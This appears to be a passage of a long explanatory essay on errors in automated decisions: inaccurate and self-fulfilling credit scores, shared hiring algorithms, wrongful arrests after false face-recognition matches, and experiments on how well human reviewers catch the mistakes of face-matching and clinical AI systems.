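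A 5% rate of costly errors among the 225 million American adults who had a score in 2020 would affect more than 11 million people. The study probably missed most errors in people's favour, since few people dispute those. For a lender, errors for and against borrowers partly cancel out.

The bureaus have since removed some of their least reliable data. Albanesi reports that they dropped civil judgments and many tax liens after 2016, and that in 2022 and 2023 they dropped medical debts that were paid or under $500. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had found that medical debts were often reported inaccurately. VantageScore found that leaving out either kind of information made almost no difference to its predictions, so for years people had been exposed to errors in data that barely helped lenders.

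Some errors come from attaching information to the wrong person. In 2011, a car dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his TransUnion report included an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. This is the base-rate problem again, because very few people are on the list and many law-abiding people share a name with someone who is. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the company's careless matching. It ruled that a false alert kept in TransUnion's files was not yet a concrete harm to the others.

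Bureaus also make the opposite error of failing to connect a record to its owner. The record is then kept in a "fragment file" separate from the person's main file, and a borrower whose good payments end up in one may appear to have little credit history.

### When a low score causes the default

If a bureau's mistake lowers a borrower's score, and she defaults because she has to pay more for credit, her default makes the mistaken score look accurate in the data.

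In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) measured how much a lower score itself raises the risk of default. When someone applies for a loan, the lender's check on their file can lower their score, but checks made within 14 days of each other may count as one. Duarte and Fonseca compared people just inside and just outside this cut-off, whose risk should have been nearly identical. One extra counted check lowered the score by five points on average. This did not make people with clean records more likely to default, but it raised the default rate over two years by 3.2 percentage points among people who already had bad marks on file. For this second group, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling.

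Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* describes similar evidence from a rule change in March 2020 that raised some people's scores but not those of others with similar risk. Raising a score by one standard deviation reduced defaults over the next year by 76%. The change came at the start of the pandemic, when access to credit may have mattered more than usual.

This means that a score's measured accuracy can make it look better than it is. Duarte and Fonseca show that a scorer who wanted accurate forecasts would try to limit the defaults that the score causes. A scorer who wanted only to separate defaulters from everyone else would have no reason to do this, because each default that a low score causes makes the separation look better. Both of the earlier studies used the AUC, which measures separation.

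### Why the next lender may say no too

Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants. If lenders' errors were independent, a creditworthy applicant who tried three lenders would have a 0.8% chance of being refused by all three. If all three use the same score from the same file with the same cut-off, the chance is still 20%. The extra credit checks from repeated applications may also lower the applicant's score.

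Real lenders fall between these extremes. They choose different cut-offs, and a person's score can differ between bureaus, but the variety is limited. According to Albanesi, FICO's was the only score permitted from 1996 to 2019 for mortgages backed by the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders. Their regulator now plans to retire the classic FICO score by 2028 (Informative Research, *FHFA Sets Timeline to Retire Classic FICO by 2028*). Credit scores also affect who gets housing and sometimes who gets a job (*Credit Scores and Inequality across the Life Cycle*, 2026). The European Union's top court has ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

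Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the best large study of it, uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4 million applications to 156 employers. The company trained a model for each client and, on average, advised against 42% of applications. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. If the recommendations had been independent, only about 0.1% would have, even if the company had advised against half of all applications.

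The employers mostly used different models, but the models drew on the same stored games. If an applicant played badly one afternoon, that result could affect their applications to other jobs for 330 days. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would have had to try 25 models to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

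Some of this pattern may have causes other than monoculture. Most employers should reject a person who would be bad at most jobs, even if they decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and rejections looked independent. But the researchers had invented the applicants and made them about equally attractive as candidates, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much real applicants' rejections would overlap without a shared vendor.

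If lenders used different models, an applicant wrongly refused by one might be approved by another, because equally accurate models often disagree about individuals. But in recent tests of language models, errors overlapped more as models became more accurate, and the same may turn out to be true of credit models. No choice of model will help if the applicant's credit file is wrong. Using different models also gives more chances to people who won't repay. If each of three lenders independently approved 20% of these applicants, 49% of them would get a loan from at least one. Such loans are costly for lenders, and often for the borrowers as well.

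### What scoring replaced

Lenders reply that the alternative to a flawed score is a loan officer, who may be worse. The evidence mostly supports them. Einav, Jenkins and Levin found in *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013) that when a large car-finance company adopted automated scoring, its profits rose by roughly $1,000 per loan and profitability varied less between dealerships, apparently because the score made up for uneven local judgement. Bakker and colleagues cite a large literature on racial gaps in lending, especially where loan officers have discretion.

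Blattner and Nelson also looked for prejudice among mortgage lenders. If lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard, minority borrowers who barely qualified for a loan should default less often than other borrowers who barely qualified. The default rates were similar, at 6.9% and 6.3%. This test can't detect the harm from noisy scores, because a lender can apply the same standard to everyone and still know less about some of them.

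Scores also cover more people than they used to. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, found that the share of American adults with a score rose from 81.6% in 2010 to 87.5% in 2020. In 2020, only 2.7% had no credit record, and another 9.8% had a record too sparse or too old to score. They also corrected the widely quoted 2010 estimate of adults with no record from 11% to 5.8%. Having a score doesn't guarantee a loan, though, and a person with a very low score may be no better off than one with none.

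The lenders' argument is a good reason to prefer scores to unaided judgement, but not to rely on scores alone. In Blattner and Nelson's model, removing lenders' other information, such as an applicant's debts relative to income and what the lender has learned from dealing with them, mainly widened the gap between groups in wrongful refusals. This suggests that lenders should check people with thin files more closely before refusing them. However, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that if predictions are less certain for some groups, treating uncertain cases differently will affect those groups more, and asks whether that could be unlawful discrimination. A slower decision still seems better than a wrongful refusal, provided the extra check doesn't become another way of turning people down.

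Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet, because people need credit to build a credit record. Blattner has suggested that banks lend to some people with low scores and see who repays. A bank could spread the cost of that experiment over its other loans, but an applicant with a thin file can't show that she repays until somebody lends to her.

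## Case reports: wrongful arrests after a false face match

Lawyers and reporters have used charging documents, bank records and police memos to reconstruct several arrests that followed a false face match. They could do so because, unlike a refused borrower, who can't prove that she would have repaid, a wrongly arrested person can sometimes prove that he was elsewhere.

### Angela Lipps and the Fargo bank fraud

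In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search that returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old Tennessee grandmother who had never been to North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint in her later lawsuit, the investigator had searched with the photograph on the fake card rather than one from the banks' cameras.

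Even a perfect face matcher could only have identified the person pictured on the card, and a thief can put someone else's face on a fake card. Police should first have compared Lipps with the woman in the video. The complaint lists differences between the two women in build, facial features and tattoos.

Lucas Heck, the Fargo detective who requested the arrest warrant, appears to have relied on the match and on a look at Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Comparing her pictures with the search image was a poor test because the software had picked her out for her resemblance to the face in that image, so she was likely to look similar whether or not she was the thief.

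Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told A&E that police could have sought her phone's location history. This could have given them evidence of her whereabouts that did not depend on her looks. He also said police had the thief's fingerprints and DNA. If so, comparing them with hers might have cleared her before anyone went to her house.

Prosecutors then reviewed the file and decided there was enough evidence to charge her. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* reports that the charging documents mentioned software, so prosecutors could see it was involved. But Lipps alleges that Heck didn't disclose that the match came from the fake card, or that such a match is only a lead, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She also says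 West Fargo police thought the result was too weak to support charges by itself. A judge who knew all this might have asked what other evidence the police had.

US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting. She spent 163 days in custody, rounded up to six months in most reports. She spent the first 108 days in a Tennessee jail. For part of that time, the authorities were dealing with alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case, so the false match may not account for all 108 days. She spent the other 55 days in jail in North Dakota, where she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond.

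Fargo police say that for the first 36 of those 55 days nobody told them she was in custody, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman’s Wrongful Jailing*. Going by the dates in Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, they took another two weeks to interview her properly. By then her lawyer had asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while the thief was in Fargo. Prosecutors dropped the charges five days after the interview. The purchases dated from the spring, so an interview in July could have ended the case about five months earlier.

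The jail released her on Christmas Eve with four cents and no winter coat. She had been unable to pay her bills from jail and had lost her home, her car and her dog.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, at first defended the investigation. He said the detectives had done more than rely on the match, prosecutors had found probable cause, and "the system isn't perfect". He added that an officer had offered Lipps money for a hotel and that she could have asked the jail for a coat. In March 2026 he acknowledged "investigative errors" and said the detectives should not have used the face recognition tool. Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, reports that Zibolski apologized to the community but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Prosecutors had dropped the charges "without prejudice", so they can bring them again. Her lawyers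 asked for a statement that she had no part in the fraud but hadn't received one when she sued.

Lipps is seeking $10 million from the city and Heck. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). That request was pending in early December 2026.

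### The same mistakes in other cases

The table compares Lipps's arrest with four others.

| | Alleged crime | What backed up the match | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, 2020 | Stealing watches from a shop in Detroit | A photo line-up | Overnight |
| Kimberlee Williams, 2021 | Bank fraud in Maryland | Detectives' comparison of photographs | Six months |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, Florida | A photo line-up | One night |
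| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Bank fraud in Fargo | A detective's comparison of photographs | 163 days |
| Alvi Choudhury, 2026 | Burglary in Milton Keynes, England | Officers' comparison of photographs | Nearly 10 hours |

In all five cases, the main support for the match was somebody's opinion that two faces looked alike.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recounts that they held him overnight before showing him two images from the shop's camera, and that he told them, "No, this is not me." The police could have shown him the images at his home before arresting him.

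Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma when someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator sent an image of the thief to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. In a memo quoted in an ACLU letter (2026), the investigator told detectives in the first county that the lead came from face recognition software, but did not say who had run the search or how. He told detectives in the other two counties only that the thief had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation. Those detectives may have taken the first county's suspicion as separate evidence, although it came from the same false match.

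Police arrested Robert Dillon over an incident in which a man approached a child at a McDonald's more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) reports that software had rated him a "93%" match to a grainy image. That score measures how similar two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same man. A restaurant employee then picked him out of a line-up. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), police didn't tell the court that an employee had called the suspect a "regular", that Dillon said he had never been to the city, or that a search of licence plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) notes that the officer who swore out the warrant application became a corporal four months after the arrest.

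As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests involving matches from the British police database. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a few months later, after a match from that database, police handcuffed Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton, 100 miles from the burglary. He offered evidence that he had work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody. He has a beard, and says the burglar in the footage had none and looked about 18.

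Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the software, but said publicly that it was based on the officers' own visual assessment. Both may be true, since the officers were assessing a photograph that the software had returned. The police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him before, in 2021. They now have a second one, which future searches could also match.

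These cases are not all alike. No witness identified Kimberlee Williams, and Lipps's charging documents did mention the software. But four of the people in the table lived far from the crime. Police could have checked where each of them had been, and no published account describes them successfully doing so before the arrest.

### Line-ups and mistaken eyewitnesses

Eyewitnesses misidentified people long before software could match faces, and these mistakes contributed to most of the early American convictions that DNA testing overturned. A false match can cause a witness to make such a mistake. Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested after showing a witness a line-up that included the photograph the software had found.

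Suppose a witness picks the real culprit out of a line-up 60% of the time. An innocent man whom police found through a phone record probably looks no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up, so the witness might pick him 5% of the time. An innocent man found through a face search is there because he looks like the culprit, so the witness might pick him 40% of the time. If each suspect was 10% likely to be guilty before the line-up, being picked raises the probability to 57% for the phone-record suspect but only to 14% for the face-search suspect. The witness may be equally honest and confident in both cases.

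A second opinion about the face can share the face match's error, because both depend on what the person looks like. Bank records, phone locations and fingerprints can also mislead, but their errors don't come from the person's appearance, so they are much better checks on a match. After Robert Williams sued, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law. The next section covers experiments on how well people catch a matcher's mistakes.

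Wessler says a face match is about as reliable as an anonymous tip. That is unfair to the best software, which is probably far more accurate than most witnesses when the photographs are good and the culprit is in the database, but it fairly describes what the Maryland detectives received. A defence lawyer can ask a witness how far away she was standing and whether the light was poor. Nobody could have asked similar questions about Kimberlee Williams's match, such as how many photographs the software had searched and what score it required, without first finding out who ran the search.

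### A live camera arrest

The cases so far began with a search of stored photographs, but Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (2026) describes an arrest at a live camera deployment in Britain. Police held the man, a 59-year-old roofer, for 24 hours and took him to court before he could clear his name. According to news reports, the system had falsely matched him to a man who stole £300 of furniture from IKEA.

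It is unclear whether the camera confused him with another man or correctly matched him to a photograph of himself that police should never have put on the watchlist. The news reports imply the first explanation, but Big Brother Watch also called on police to reveal how many innocent people they had put on watchlists, which would fit the second. The 24 hours in custody are perhaps slight evidence for the second too. Police can often discover a mistaken identity by taking fingerprints, but fingerprints wouldn't help a man whose own name was wrongly on the list.

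Whether the watchlist was wrong would affect both who is to blame and how police count the alert. If it was wrong, they would count the alert as correct, and the arrest would be missing from the count of false alerts.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered whether police may arrest someone on a face match alone. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on face recognition.

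Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. For now, Meredith has denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

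When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a suit this early, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Meredith therefore decided that Osorio can sue Kilmer if Kilmer did what Osorio alleges, but not whether he did it. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win by showing that he had other evidence. Other courts, including the one in North Dakota hearing Lipps's case, may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. Lipps's argument about the warrant may also be harder to make, because Fargo's charging documents disclosed the use of software.

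The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and she spent 10 hours in jail. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed her suit, because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Face recognition was only part of the case against Woodruff. If a line-up counts as corroboration, the rule in *Osorio* would not have protected the seven people police arrested after a line-up.

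Many police departments already had a written rule like Meredith's. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy treats a match only as a lead. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) likewise provides that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause. The Reno, Nevada, officer who arrested Jason Killinger testified that a match required corroboration, that he had none, and that the arrest should never have happened (Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*). *Osorio* adds the prospect that a detective who ignores such a policy will have to defend himself in court.

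### How many wrongful arrests there have been

The ACLU knew of 15 such arrests in the United States by June 2026. Its list of the states where they happened doesn't include Kentucky, so Osorio's case brings the total to at least 16. The earliest was in 2019.

The true number is probably higher. The public learned of Kimberlee Williams's arrest only in 2026, five years after it happened. Many people may never find out that a face search led the police to them, especially if the warrant application doesn't mention it. Others may plead guilty to get out of jail, or be too relieved to sue when prosecutors drop the charges.

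The known cases are also likely to be the ones that were easiest to prove. Four of the 14 people on Yu and Wessler's list lived far from the crime, which makes for a good alibi. A man who lives two streets from the robbery and was at home alone has no bank records to clear him, and he may be in prison. Failures to check an alibi will therefore be over-represented among the known cases, because a wrongful arrest is much more likely to come to light if there was a good alibi to find.

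Case reports can show how a false match leads to an arrest, but not how often it does. If American police had run 100,000 searches since 2019, 16 wrongful arrests would be one for every 6,250 searches, or one for every 625,000 if they had run 10 million. British police inspectors have counted the searches in Britain, but an American total would need to include searches that one agency runs for another, as in the Lipps and Dillon cases, and searches by people on an email list. Even a reliable rate per search would be of little use to a suspect, who would want to know what share of the arrests that follow a match are of the wrong person.

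The cases do give a better idea of the harm a false match can cause. British forces wanted a lower match threshold partly because a false match was supposed to take up only the time an officer spends ruling it out. Lipps lost 163 days and her home, and Kimberlee Williams lost her job. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man whose wrongful arrest by Jacksonville officers cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived. The average harm from a false match depends mostly on how often officers skip the check that would rule it out, so anyone setting a threshold has to estimate how often that will happen.

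Police can get most of the benefit of face matching without arresting anyone on a match alone. The real thief's bank records will normally be consistent with the match, so checking them takes police some time but prevents few correct arrests. Police forces reply that face matching solves crimes. The Kentucky model policy states that it helps investigations and increases public safety, and London's street cameras led to 962 arrests in a year. Sixteen known mistakes in seven years may seem acceptable given these benefits, but an arrest isn't a solved crime, and some of those offenders would have been caught anyway.

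The exception is a suspect who may hurt someone while the police are still checking. Dillon's case comes closest, since a man who has tried to lure one child may try again. But Robert Williams and Kimberlee Williams were both arrested more than a year after the thefts, so taking a few more days to check their stories would have made little difference to anyone else.

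## Experiments on human reviewers

Police forces and hospitals often defend a model with a known error rate by saying that a person checks every result. British police chiefs used this argument to justify a lower match threshold. But in most of the wrongful arrests described above, someone had compared the faces and accepted the software's match. Experiments can measure how often reviewers accept a wrong result, because the researchers know which results are wrong.

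### When a check removes errors

Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer working alone would be wrong in 10%. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 10% of the model's errors, so both are wrong in 0.2% of all cases. But the reviewer may find the same cases hard. If the reviewer misses 60% of the model's errors, both are wrong in 1.2% of all cases. This can happen even if the reviewer is still wrong in only 10% of cases overall, and it takes a correlation of just 0.24 between the two sets of errors.

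Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the model, enough time to judge when they should, and preferably some information the model didn't have. Even then, they may defer to the model because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. This bias can lead reviewers to miss errors they would not have made alone.

Reviewers can also add errors by overturning right answers. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors, the reviewer corrects 0.8% of all cases. Overall accuracy then falls if the reviewer also overturns more than about 1 in 120 of the model's right answers. Lower overall accuracy may be acceptable where a false match could lead to an arrest.

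### Picking a face from a list

The best-known experiment on checking face searches is from the Australian passport office. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used software from Cognitec, whose product searches the British police database. For each new passport photograph, the software found the eight most similar faces among more than a million others. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether any of the eight showed the same person. Half of the lists of eight included a match.

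| Reviewers | Number tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport staff who check such lists at work | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists, slightly more than the passport staff were, but would never have caught a fraudster.

The examiners had more training, but they may also have been better at the task to begin with. Among all the passport officers, accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% and was unrelated to years in the job. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, scored 76% on a test of this kind. So choosing reviewers by testing them may work at least as well as training them. The examiners overlooked true matches about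 as often as everyone else but picked the wrong face much less often, which is a useful advantage in police work.

This was a hard test because the adult photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average. A detective may have more time and a more recent photograph to compare, but crime scene images are usually worse than passport photographs.

Newer experiments also find that people often pick the wrong person. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, copied the layout of the Italian police's search system, which always returns 50 candidates. Their 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in the list, where they could compare any candidate side by side with the original. When the person wasn't in the list, participants still picked someone 28% of the time if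 they saw a grid of faces, and about 40% if they saw one or four faces at a time. The layout didn't significantly affect how often they found a person who was in the list, so the grid seems to reduce wrong picks without reducing correct ones.

In Stewart and Kukucka (2025), *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 people recruited online acted as examiners. They saw a real security-camera image of a robber beside three lookalikes, all presumably innocent, and 74% named one of the three as the robber. Most participants failed an attention check, so a careful examiner would probably do better.

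### Why software finds convincing strangers

A random stranger will rarely look enough like the robber to fool a careful reviewer. But software that searches millions of photographs puts the closest lookalikes at the top of the list, so a larger database makes correct identification harder for both the reviewer and the software.

White and colleagues found that participants did slightly better on non-white faces (52%) than on white ones (48%), although people usually do worse with faces of an ethnicity other than their own. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white faces to choose from and may have found closer lookalikes for white applicants as a result.

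The resemblance that misled the software can also mislead the reviewer, as it can mislead a witness in a line-up held after a face search. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues had 111 people rate how similar pairs of faces looked. For pairs that showed the same person, the ratings correlated at 0.54 with a face matcher's scores. People can therefore catch some of a matcher's errors, such as a match between a man and a woman, but they are likely to make many of the others themselves.

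### How a label changes the decision

People also judge a pair of faces differently once they know what the software decided. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs to judge. Some saw no labels. For the others, the researchers labelled each pair "same person" or "different people" without regard to the truth. When a pair showed two different people, these volunteers wrongly accepted it as a match 25% of the time if it was labelled "same person" and 17% of the time if it was labelled "different people".

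The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but didn't make them worse at telling faces apart. The effect was similar to a police force changing the threshold on its software. It was the same whether the researchers said the labels came from a computer or another person. Still, the volunteers rejected three-quarters of the false "same person" labels.

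In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge 78 pairs of faces on their own, then showed them the answers of a system they knew was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%. The system's answers led them to correct 1,513 wrong judgements and to abandon 138 right ones. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

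The participants were more accurate with the system's help than without it, but less accurate than the system alone. Their review raised the error rate from 7.7% to 21%, mostly because they rejected correct answers. The experiment put them at a disadvantage, since they were untrained and couldn't look at the faces again after learning that the system's answer differed from theirs. Still, a force that uses an excellent matcher can't assume that an ordinary reviewer will make its results more accurate.

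### Two scores for the same applicant

Most of these participants had nothing at stake. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on real decisions at a selective American university to test whether an applicant's chances depended on which of two similarly accurate models the university happened to use.

Both models predicted whether the university would admit an applicant. They used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on one earlier year of applications and the other on two. Their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88 on one set of past applications, and 0.81 and 0.82 on another. Each turned its prediction into a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers didn't know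 which model the score came from.

The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%. The university admitted 4.4% of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance. It also didn't grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened, although one would expect it to if officers were following the scores.

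Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. The experiment rules out an average effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of applicants get in, so one extra point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter, which most applicants would care about. The result is therefore good evidence that officers didn't follow the score mechanically, but weaker evidence that the score made no difference.

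This is encouraging for people like Kasey, about whom good models disagree, because it suggests that a reviewer can keep an arbitrary choice between models from becoming an arbitrary decision. However, the officers may have done this by paying little attention to the score, in which case the score also did little good. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this happened or whether officers valued the score but sensibly discounted small differences.

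The officers were also in a good position to disagree with the models, because they had letters of recommendation that the models hadn't used, and the university treated the score only as a hint about which applications deserved attention. A detective, by contrast, often knows nothing about a man until the software returns his name, and may then have only his photograph to judge by.

In practice, other reviewers have used their freedom to disagree with a model to correct its errors, but some have introduced errors of their own. Lee and colleagues cite research finding that staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges could depart from a recommendation based on a risk score and more often did so to impose harsher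 conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Researchers have given clinicians wrong advice to see whether they would notice. The table shows how often the clinicians ended up wrong in three such experiments. It also shows how many errors would remain if a model were wrong 2% of the time and the same share of its errors went uncorrected.

| Clinicians and task | Wrong after wrong advice | Errors left from a 2% error rate |
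|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 80% | 1.6% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 75% | 1.5% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 55% | 1.1% |
| Mostly nurses, short written cases | 50% | 1.0% |
| Doctors and final-year students, heart sounds | 42% | 0.8% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced the mammogram figures. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three levels of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones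 got most of those mammograms wrong.

The nurses' figure is from a pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026). On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. So asking staff whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they will catch its mistakes.

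In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) told 48 doctors and final-year medical students that an AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The participants then used the system to help them classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal. The system was right about 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants correctly classified about 81% of the first ten, fewer than the system did, and about 58% of the last ten. They caught more than half of the system's errors at the end, but they would have done better without its advice. Only one in eight reported noticing that the system had got worse.

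These experiments could understate how well review works, because real clinicians know more about their patients and can order another test. But they could also overstate it, because the systems were wrong far more often than a good model would be, and people tend to miss what they rarely see. Mueller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. If the same is true of a model's errors, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them as the model improves.

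Some clinicians rely on AI much less. The nurses' study cites a contrasting result from Küper and colleagues, who found that 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice and mostly trusted their own judgement. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomized trial with real patients, doctors who had a chatbot's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, although it doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong one.

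### What might make review work better

Reviewers can make their own judgement before they see the model's to reduce automation bias, but experiments on this have had mixed results. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), trainee teachers who saw misleading advice first did clearly worse than a group with no AI, while those who judged first did about as well as that group. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first didn't help the half of the participants who did it. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice from the start.

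The heart-sound participants' first answers were no less accurate in the later blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell and they too often changed them to match the system's. Judging first may therefore work better if the reviewer can't revise the answer afterwards. A hospital could record the reviewer's judgement and the system's, and send any disagreement to someone else. Howard and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for face matching, and Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining independent human and algorithmic judgements was more accurate than using either alone.

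A second human reviewer should also help, and European law already requires one for some face matches. If one reviewer misses 60% of a model's errors, a 2% error rate falls to 1.2%. Adding a second reviewer who independently misses 60% lowers it to about 0.7%, but one who misses the same errors as the first doesn't lower it further. Howard and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment on face matching, pairs of people did better than individuals, but not as well as they would have if their errors had been independent.

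Showing how certain the model is can help as well. Mueller and colleagues compared people who saw a face matcher's similarity score, which let them see which verdicts were doubtful, with people who saw only the verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Of the 160 pairs, 16 were mismatches, and the matcher was right about all of them. Both groups improved by about the same amount. But those who saw only the verdict became more willing to call any pair a match, and the verdict changed their confidence as much on pairs close to the matcher's threshold as on clear ones.

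A score that means little can still influence people. Stewart and Kukucka randomly gave their three lookalikes "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84, and participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the robber. The scores didn't affect whom they named as the robber. In a separate task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly described one of the men as having committed similar crimes before, and participants named him most often. Examiners can compare faces without knowing a candidate's criminal record, so a police force could hide it from them until they have decided.

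The order of a list can also mislead reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was at the top. Shuffling every list would at least keep the software's top-ranked print from always having this advantage.
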